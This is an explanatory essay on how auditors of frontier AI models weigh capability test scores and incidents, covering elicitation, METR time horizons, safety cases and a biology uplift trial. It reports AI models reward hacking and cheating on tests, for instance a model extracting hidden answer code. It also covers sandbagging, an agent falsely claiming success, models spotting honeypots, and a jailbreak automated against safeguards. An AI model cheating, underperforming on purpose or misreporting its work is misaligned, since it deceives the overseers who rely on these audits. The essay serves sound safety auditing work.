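# Evidence standards for auditing frontier AI models from capability tests and a few incidents

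## What an audit of a frontier AI model is asked to show

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable when developers build them. Examples include the large language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers test these models and publish claims about how safe they are. An audit is an independent check of such claims, or of the systems and practices behind them, against stated criteria. Auditors often need non-public information because companies keep much of the relevant detail confidential.

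Auditors of frontier models mostly have two kinds of evidence: scores from tests of what a model can do, and documented incidents in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised scope. The scores may fill dozens of tables, while there may be only one or two incidents. The auditor has to use this evidence to reach a judgment that a company, a regulator or a customer will rely on. This is difficult because both kinds of evidence are ambiguous. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the test failed to detect it. A single known incident may be the only one in a billion runs, or there may have been others that nobody noticed.

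Evidence standards for audits became a pressing problem in 2026. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) attacked business and government websites while evaluators were testing their hacking ability, and the heads of leading AI companies then committed to outside evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside organisations. Nobody had settled what evidence these evaluators should treat as sufficient. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*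 noted that no standard existed for a rigorous audit, and OpenAI acknowledged that embedded evaluations had none either, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### How an audit differs from an evaluation

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do on defined tasks under stated conditions, whereas an audit reaches a verdict on a claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation running it, and "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit in the paper's sense draws on both.

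Some audits examine a developer's tests instead of the model itself. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, agreed to spend six weeks at OpenAI examining the company's alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the aim is to learn how well those evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

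An auditor can also examine an argument. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that its models at or below the level of Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* assessed that argument using non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This finding is about the quality of the argument and is compatible with the risk being very low.

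Before judging whether a score is high or low, an auditor also needs to know whether the tested system is the same as the one in use. A developer runs many versions of a model at once, with different tools, filters and permissions. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one component correctly and then draws a wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, an audit might find the public chatbot well controlled but miss an internal research model with much broader permissions. Or the company might connect a new tool to the chatbot a week later, and the finding would no longer apply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes that results may depend substantially on how evaluators configure the system.

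### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists several kinds of safety claim that developers publish, including claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, that mitigations are adequate and that the remaining risk is acceptable. When weighing evidence, it helps to reduce these to four claims about a harmful act X, such as breaking into a protected computer network without human help: the model can do X, the model cannot do X, the model rarely does X, and the safeguards stop X.

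**The model can do X.** This is a claim about capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The auditor infers the capability from observed successes, and has to check that no human gave undisclosed help and that the answer was not in the training data. One success that passes these checks shows that the model can sometimes do X, and repeated successes show that it does so reliably.

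Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe such results as lower bounds on what a model can do. They also caution against applying test scores to real-world tasks. If a model answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set, we can expect it to answer a similar share of other questions from that set, but we can't infer from this how often it would succeed at real break-ins.

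**The model cannot do X.** A safety argument that rests on this claim is called an inability argument, and the evidence for it is much harder to get. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not draw it out. Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's strongest performance, can change a result completely. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type. Another team then gave the same model a better harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control logic through which a model carries out a task), and the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

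An auditor who wants to show that a model cannot do something therefore needs evidence about the testers as well as the model, including what tools they built, how long they kept trying, and whether they trained the model further on the task. Researchers disagree about how much even this evidence can show. Barnett and Thiergart hold that behavioural tests cannot establish an upper bound on capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the weaker claim that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Barnett and Thiergart relax their position when the concern is human misuse, because the testers then only need to be better than the attackers at finding what the model can do. This suggests that an auditor could more easily support the narrower claim that nobody with a certain level of skill and money could get the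 model to do X.

**The model rarely does X.** This claim is about the model's propensity, which is how often it does X in a given setting when it is able to. Estimating propensity from incidents requires knowing the exposure, meaning the number of runs, attempts or hours in which an incident could have happened. California's attorney general, in a suit against OpenAI, alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That count alone doesn't give a rate, because 80 incidents would be 0.8% of ten thousand runs but 0.000008% of a billion.

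The setting matters just as much. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce researchers changed only who appeared to be giving the tasks. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work at AI labs. The rate of a behaviour measured in a laboratory may therefore differ from its rate in ordinary use. Evaluators sometimes build "honeypots", situations in which a model could do harm seemingly unobserved. Barnett and Thiergart point out that bad behaviour in a honeypot demonstrates a problem, but good behaviour is not robust evidence that there is none, because a capable model might recognise the trap.

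**The safeguards stop X.** A safeguard is a technical measure or process that a developer uses to prevent an AI system from causing harm, such as a filter on requests or a limit on what an agent may access. This claim covers the model and its safeguards together, so the evidence has to come from skilled people trying to get past the safeguards in the configuration that users receive. When the US and UK AI safety institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, they treated safeguard effectiveness as a separate domain, alongside biological, cyber and software-development capabilities (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

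If evaluators measure a model's capability with its safeguards switched on, they can mistake a refusal for an inability. Brundage and colleagues therefore say that an auditor may need access both to versions with minimal mitigations, to measure capability, and to the production versions, to measure protection. Safeguards that withstand every attack testers try may still fail against attacks they didn't think of. The 2025 Singapore Consensus gives the example of a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users wrote in an unusual code, a weakness that researchers found only after release.

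A single incident is much stronger evidence about some of these claims than others. Suppose an agent breaks into a network during a test, and investigators establish that the model itself did it. That supports the claim that the model can do this and refutes the claim that it cannot. It also shows that the safeguards in place that day did not always work. But it is almost no help in judging whether the model does this rarely until someone reports how many opportunities it had.

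### What an evidence standard has to settle

Two auditors can agree on every fact above and still reach opposite verdicts because they apply different standards. An evidence standard specifies who bears the burden of proof, how strong the evidence must be, and what happens when it is inconclusive.

The burden of proof falls on the party whose position fails if no one presents evidence. Safety engineers commonly place it on the developer through a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. Under an earlier Anthropic policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic would produce a similar "affirmative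 case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company some credit for this but finds too little detail on how it would demonstrate that reduction.

If a model can be released unless a test reveals danger, the burden of proof falls on the testers instead of the developer. This makes a large difference when the tests are weak. Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task in a test that did little to draw out its abilities. That result would clear the model for release under this rule, but it would not be enough if the developer had to show that the model cannot do the task.

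Auditors in other industries describe the strength of their assurance as "limited" or "reasonable". Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for AI. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could detect deliberate deception by the company, though they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at the lowest level. Lower levels may suffice where a mistaken audit would do little damage. That seems sound, but it means readers need to know the level of an audit to learn much from the fact that a model passed it.

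People tend not to make the third choice, which is what to do if an audit is inconclusive. Such an audit might block a release, restrict it to certain users, trigger more tests, or go on the record while the release proceeds. For the February 2026 Risk Report, METR issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public text as the review anticipated (METR, 2026). Revision is a reasonable remedy for a badly supported argument, but it does not by itself settle what should happen to the model in the meantime. If nobody has decided that beforehand, whatever was already under way will probably continue.

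### The likelihood ratio

"How strong" needs a measure, and a simple one is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence does not discriminate between the two. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds held beforehand by the ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

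In an invented case, a model attempts a break-in task ten times and fails every time. One hypothesis is that it cannot do the task, which would make ten failures certain. A rival hypothesis is that the model can do it and the harness is good, so each attempt has a 30% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the probability of ten failures under the rival hypothesis is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. The likelihood ratio in favour of inability is then 1/0.028, or roughly 35, which is strong evidence.

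The same ten failures are almost no evidence against a different rival hypothesis, that the model can do the task but the harness is so clumsy that each attempt would succeed only 1% of the time. Under that hypothesis, ten failures have a probability of about 0.90, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.1.

Someone who initially gave each of the three hypotheses a probability of one third would now give about 52% to inability, 1.5% to the capable model in a good harness and 47% to the capable model in a clumsy one. The probability that the model has the dangerous ability would fall only from 67% to 48%, even though the model failed every time.

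Repeating the test in the clumsy harness adds little evidence. A hundred straight failures there would raise the ratio against that rival hypothesis only to about 2.7. Ten failures in a better harness, where the hidden ability would appear in 30% of attempts, would raise it to 35. Neither figure accounts for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model in a test. A model that sandbagged consistently would fail in the better harness too, so the ratio against that hypothesis would stay close to 1 however many attempts the testers made.

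## What a capability profile measures

In the hypothetical break-in test, ten failures were strong evidence of inability when the harness was good and almost no evidence when it was clumsy. Real scores also depend on test conditions, so a capability profile gives a model's results across several abilities, together with the conditions and uncertainty of each result.

### Building a profile

An evaluator starts by choosing which abilities to measure, and in an audit that choice depends on the harm at issue. If the concern is that a model might break into networks without human help, the relevant abilities include finding software flaws and keeping track of a plan over many steps.

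The evaluator then needs tasks that represent those abilities. A well-documented example is METR's "time horizon", which measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can complete by how long they take a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. Where it lacks reliable human times, it mostly uses experts' estimates.

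The next step is to choose the harness and the budget. METR tries a new model on a small development set, picks a harness that suits it and repairs spurious failures before running the model on a larger, separate test set. If METR tuned the harness on the test tasks, the score would partly reflect the tuning and might not hold for new tasks. The budget limits each run's time and its tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

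METR makes six independent runs per task. Software and staff flag runs in which the agent may have received credit without doing the work, and several people review those runs before METR settles the scores. METR also checks whether the token limit was too tight. The runs should take about a day, but with restarts and reviews the process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

METR fits an S-shaped curve to the scores to predict an agent's chance of success from the time a human takes to do the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model has a two-hour horizon, METR predicts that it would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The model is typically several times faster than the human on the tasks it completes.

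The last step is to report the uncertainty. If a model succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts, its estimated success rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%. That interval is too narrow if the attempts are not independent, and repeated runs of one task usually aren't. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a model always solves a task, repeating it adds almost no information. Running each of 20 tasks six times may therefore provide little more information than 20 independent results, despite producing 120 runs.

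METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. METR computes its intervals by resampling runs, tasks and whole families of related tasks.

The interval does not capture all of the uncertainty. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random noise. METR had measured human times for only five of the suite's 31 tasks with an estimated length of eight hours or more. Correcting a statistical mistake later lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

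In a METR post on the method's limitations (2026), one of the method's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. *How to game the METR plot*, an outside critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, another LessWrong post, objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and the much later Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the later model was plainly more capable. It accepts that the trend is visible over several years. So the criticism mainly affects comparisons between models released within a year or so of each other, which auditors of new models often want to make.

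### Benchmark scores and abilities

The simplest profile is a list of scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. It's easy to produce, but each score depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks as well as on the model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a popular mathematics benchmark. That score doesn't help predict whether the model will solve a particular problem from the benchmark, even one known to be very easy or very hard.

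They instead rate tasks and models on the same scales. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and modelling other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0, where the task makes no such demand, to 5 and above, with three example tasks at each level. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample as a check, and their agreed ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale.

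To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, so that a failure is more likely to reflect the ability in question. They then fit a curve of roughly this form:

P(success at demand level d) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here k is the steepness of the curve and a is the model's ability, defined as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences. If k were 1, it would answer about 79% of questions correctly at level 3 and 33% at level 5.

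The same model answered 62% of the natural-science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues note that duplicating the level-5 questions many times would lower this percentage to below 40%, while the model's ability would stay at 4.3. They call the percentage "performance" and use "ability" for the quantity that doesn't change with the mix of questions. By this definition, most published "capability" scores measure performance.

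An auditor can also use the scales to check construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is named for. A civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also demanded considerable competence on almost every other scale. Some benchmarks for reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they would barely register an improvement. An auditor who listed these scores in a profile as "logical reasoning" and "temporal reasoning" would mislabel them.

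The approach is useful to an auditor only if the scales predict results on new tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested this with AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average success rate for every question. The predictor based on demand ratings averaged 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it had not seen and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model they trained on the question text did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones.

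That improves on a list of averages, but the accuracy fell most on new benchmarks for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Auditors of frontier models mostly deal with these models. Zhou and colleagues attribute some of the decline to a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models. *Nature* published the work in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, but the most accurate model tested, OpenAI's o1, is several generations old. Few of the questions required a model to act in an environment, so the results don't show that the scales can predict how an agent will do on a break-in that takes thousands of steps.

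METR also disagrees, in effect, with Zhou and colleagues about what the length of a task means. METR uses human time as its scale of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues also rate tasks by human time, which they call "volume", but they classify it as extraneous. Their example is an exercise made of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time would pass the exercise only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), although the exercise needs no more mathematical ability than a single addition. METR tries to exclude this effect by requiring tasks that can't be split into independent pieces. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem. Still, a model's horizon could grow because it makes fewer slips per step or because it plans better, and the horizon alone doesn't distinguish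 the two.

### Profiling a model for one application

A different response to the weakness of general benchmarks is to give up on general abilities and measure the model in the application where someone will use it. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, set out such a method in October 2026. They all work at EPAM Systems, a software company, and they wanted to help engineers choose a model. They tried the method on a tool that converts databases from one system to another, a chatbot that answers questions from documentation, and an agent that automates support work. It has eight steps:

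1. Define the application, including its data, its possible configurations and the attributes to measure.
2. Package the application so that the test system can run it.
3. Plan the runs and freeze the plan before executing it.
4. Execute the runs, with ordinary code computing the scores.
5. Inspect any failure, checking the test equipment before blaming the model.
6. Compare only results that come from the same data and evaluation conditions.
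7. Decide by discarding models that miss a hard requirement, and then those that another model beats on some objective and at least equals on the rest.
8. Publish the profile and watch for changes over time.

Several of the rules behind these steps would work equally well in a safety audit. An ability that nobody has measured is left blank in the profile, not scored as zero. An infrastructure failure counts as inconclusive, so it can't make a model look incapable. A dummy agent must score worse than the real ones, since otherwise the test rewards something other than the work.

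Grynets and colleagues also grade the evidence that a system succeeded. The lowest grade is the system's own report, and the highest is a comparison with the behaviour of the original system. Of the 216 database components they checked against a real database, only 108 were demonstrably correct. In the support application, the agent in the worst configuration claimed success in 55% of the runs where it had changed nothing.

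They also found that results did not carry over well between settings. Rewording an instruction raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 on a second and left it unchanged on a third. They caution that some of their comparisons rest on small samples or single runs. An application-specific profile is deliberately narrow, so it suits an auditor who can name the system and its use in advance. A general-purpose model, however, has more uses than anyone could list. Common scales cover more of those uses but predict performance in each less well.

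### What successes and failures show

All these methods record successes and failures, which differ in what they allow an auditor to conclude. An inequality makes the difference clear:

p(h, b) ≤ p*

The left-hand side is the model's success rate with a particular harness h and budget b. The right-hand side is the highest success rate anyone could get from the model with the harnesses and budgets within their reach. Testing estimates the left-hand side. If that is 60%, the right-hand side is at least 60%, because whoever built the test has already shown one way to reach that rate. This is what evaluators mean when they call a score a lower bound. If the left-hand side is zero, the right-hand side could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

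The inequality holds for the true success rate, but a measured rate can exceed the true one by luck, so a careful auditor would use the lower end of the confidence interval. In the example of 12 successes in 20 attempts, the auditor would claim a rate of at least about 39%. The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the test. An argument that a model is unable to do something needs evidence about the right-hand side of the inequality, which a low score does not provide.

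### How harness and budget move the score

The gap between the two sides of the inequality can be large. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks, when the harness used "compaction". Compaction preserves important information as a long task fills up the model's memory. Without it, the same model would have looked less capable.

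Some changes of harness have smaller effects. METR ran five models on the same tasks before and after it moved to new testing infrastructure. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes, but task scores changed by a statistically significant amount for only two of the five models. Two reasonable general-purpose harnesses may therefore give similar results, and the serious errors probably come from harnesses that lack something the task requires.

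Budget matters at least as much. According to OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on its own cyber ranges. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even those runs did not establish the model's limit. The 59% is the largest gain OpenAI reports, and OpenAI does not give the starting score. Still, a report based only on the 10-million-token runs would have understated what the model could do. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance under that harness and budget, and stating clearly that it is only a lower bound.

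An auditor can also ask what a success would cost. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of one success is c/p. If a break-in attempt costs $50 and works only 2% of the time, an attacker who kept trying would still expect to pay only $2,500 for a success, and 50 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one. Repetition helps here because the attacker can easily tell when a break-in has succeeded. It helps much less where success is hard to verify, as it might be for a new chemical process.

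### Reward hacking, refusals, contamination and broken tasks

Harness and budget affect how much of a model's ability the test draws out. A score can also be wrong because some successes were not genuine or some failures had nothing to do with ability. Errors that inflate a score can invalidate it as a lower bound, because the measured rate may then exceed what the model could achieve by doing the task properly. Errors that lower the score leave the bound valid but less informative.

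Reward hacking inflates scores when a model finds a shortcut in the task or the scoring program and gets credit without showing the ability the test was meant to measure. An agent might find the file that contains the expected answer. Evaluators can catch this by reading transcripts, but they then have to decide which shortcuts were illegitimate. If an agent is supposed to break into a system and does so by a route the designers overlooked, that may be the ability the auditor is worried about.

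Contamination also usually inflates scores. It occurs when the tasks, the answers or close variants appeared in the training data, or when an agent can look them up during the test. The model may then be remembering a solution instead of working it out. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. Grynets and colleagues warn that private data reduces the risk without eliminating it. Keeping answers secret also doesn't prevent a milder form of contamination. The topics of METR's tasks are public, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that a developer could train a model on those topics, perhaps without intending to affect the measurement.

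Refusals lower scores because a refused task counts as a failure. OpenAI says reports should give the number of samples affected by refusals. An auditor can then tell whether a model that scored 20% tried every task and failed most of them, or refused three-quarters of the tasks and succeeded at most of the rest.

Broken tasks can raise or lower a score. A missing file may make a task impossible, and a wrong answer key may mark correct work as a failure. A task that accidentally exposes its solution can let a model pass without solving it. Such faults are common even in carefully maintained suites. In its January 2026 update, METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the description was confusing, the task was easy to reward-hack or the scoring contained errors. A task that every model fails is therefore worth checking for faults before anyone cites it as evidence of a limit.

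OpenAI lists sandbagging as a further hazard, and reading transcripts or repairing tasks may not reveal it.

### How METR corrected for reward hacking

Reward hacking has changed METR's published estimates considerably. According to OpenAI, the first-pass results for GPT-5.4 would have given a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking. When METR counted only the successes without it, the estimate for the same model fell to about 6 hours.

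The correction broke down with a later model. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness. By cheating METR means that a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

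| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each treatment makes an assumption that is hard to defend. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the estimate too low. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been the most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

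METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The two larger ones are far above 16 hours, and METR regards measurements beyond that point as unreliable with its current tasks. The smallest is below that limit, but its interval extends well past it, and the figure still depends on how many cheating attempts the reviewers detected. According to METR, the harness prompts and exact task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

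METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may well be right, but it rests on a different kind of evidence. The scores came from the company whose model METR was evaluating, and one can't tell from a trend whether a particular model departs from it.

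METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve the post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Matching the harness to the claim

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, asks evaluators to decide which claim a test should support before they choose the harness. It distinguishes three claims:

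| Claim | Harness | What the report should include |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do tasks of this type | The strongest credible setup that a capable user would reasonably use | Harness, tools, budget, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for the claimed capability |
| One model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance | The shared conditions and their known limitations |
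| The safeguards withstand an attack | A setup that produces the strongest credible attack by the adversary in question | The safeguards tested, the method of attack, the harness and the effort allowed |

It is a common mistake to treat a model's score on a standard harness as the most it can do. A standard harness makes comparisons between models fair, but it may leave out features that one of them needs to perform at its best. OpenAI cites METR's time horizon as an appropriate use of a standardised setup, because METR wants results that are comparable across models. An auditor who quotes a time horizon as the most a model can do is making a claim that the setup was not mainly designed to support.

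OpenAI describes a test of GPT-5.5's safeguards in which UK AISI's experts found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They then built a custom harness that applied the jailbreak automatically throughout long tasks. A test limited to simple prompting would have supported only the claim that the safeguards resist simple prompting.

OpenAI also wants reports to specify the exact system tested, the budget, the checks for reward hacking and similar problems, and how confirmed cases affected the scores. With that information, a reader could reconstruct a dispute like the one over GPT-5.6 Sol and recalculate the result under a different scoring rule.

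OpenAI is one of the companies that such evaluations examine. Some of its advice goes against its own interest, since stronger elicitation tends to make a model look more dangerous, but other parts could work in its favour. It asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, on the grounds that users are likely to rely on the same interface. This guards against an artificially weak harness, but it also gives the audited company influence over the tools used to test its models. The playbook also warns that safeguard tests with too large a budget can overstate a risk. This is true, but an auditor should not let the developer decide what counts as too large.

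In a footnote to the playbook, OpenAI says that it does not try to settle how outside evaluators should test claims about misalignment or propensity, and that more work is needed on how the harness affects such tests. A harness that lets an agent work for longer may also change which unintended behaviours appear. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the lack of guidance matters in practice. The cheating that spoiled the model's capability estimate was itself evidence of an undesirable propensity, but there is no agreed harness for measuring how often the model would cheat in ordinary use.

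## From test scores to the claim that a model cannot cause a given harm

A low score is a fact about one test. To get from it to the claim that a model cannot cause some harm, a developer needs further premises, and together they make up the inability argument. For a harm H, such as an unskilled attacker using the model to break into a power company's network, the premises are:

1. Causing H requires capability C.
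2. The tests cover C, so a model that had C would pass them.
3. Elicitation was adequate, meaning that the testers drew out as much ability as anyone who might cause H could.
4. The model did not underperform on purpose.
5. The model is far enough from having C to leave a margin for later improvement.

If all five premises are true and the model failed the tests, it cannot cause H for as long as the margin lasts. If any premise is false, the score no longer supports that conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. An auditor who is 90% confident in each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 59% confident that all five are true (0.9⁵).

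### The argument's place in a safety case

Several research groups worked out this kind of argument in 2024, when they adapted safety cases to frontier AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguished four ways to argue that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. A developer making an inability argument claims that the system could not cause one in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A developer making a control argument claims that the system could not do so given the safeguards around it. A developer who argues from trustworthiness concedes that the system could cause a catastrophe but claims that it would not, and one who argues from deference relies on the verdict of credible AI advisers. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start with inability arguments and move to the others as models became more capable.

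*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the document that would contain such arguments. This document states a safety objective and the conditions under which the case applies. In the paper's sketch of an inability case, a risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks and deliberately left out a numerical risk threshold. They argued that nobody can yet connect test results to such a threshold, so a precise figure would suggest more rigour than exists. A qualitative threshold seems the more honest choice, though it leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The template also lists "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence.

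Buhl and colleagues report that critics in industries that already use safety cases say they give a false sense of assurance. They found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly think they do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that in those industries a safety case stays in use from the start of development until decommissioning. Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for the decision to deploy, so anyone who later relies on a safety case built from it has to check that the case still applies.

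### From the harm to the tests

The evidence that H requires C comes from threat research and expert judgement, not from test scores. Goemans and colleagues start with a "risk model" that specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a person without technical training uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure, and becomes as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice. They advise developers to examine at least the easiest scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

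The developer then picks proxy tasks to stand for the real activity. For cyberattacks these are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player must find a hidden piece of text in a target system. To set a pass mark, the developer needs to know how novices and apprentices perform without the model, ideally from experiments with people. Experts can judge whether success in the exercises predicts success in real attacks. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on, which is one reason to have outsiders check the selection.

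Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state in *Declare and Justify* that success at a proxy task must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. Otherwise, a model could fail the proxy and still be able to cause the harm another way. As with upper limits on capability, they think developers might be able to justify this premise for human misuse. They see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, because such a system might use a method that no human would consider.

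Even carefully built tests can contain routes their designers didn't plan. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network on which UK AISI tested three OpenAI models. A configuration error let a model reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. If an auditor had used breaking into the outward-facing machines as a proxy for reaching the internal ones, a failure on the proxy would not have shown that the model couldn't reach them. The same problem can arise in real networks, which also contain configuration errors.

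### A laboratory trial of the step from score to harm

In biology, language models already outperform experts on several benchmarks, so a developer can't use low scores to argue that its model is incapable of harm. The developer might still argue that high scores don't translate into harm, since laboratory work takes hands-on skills that a written test doesn't measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomised trial.

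The trial had 153 participants with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use both the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

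The primary endpoint was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or making success 2.6 times as likely.

The likelihood ratio shows how weak this evidence is. The observed result is only about 2.6 times as probable if AI makes no difference as it is if AI doubles the success rate, when each hypothesis is given the baseline rate that best fits the data. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand would still give a doubling a probability of about 28%.

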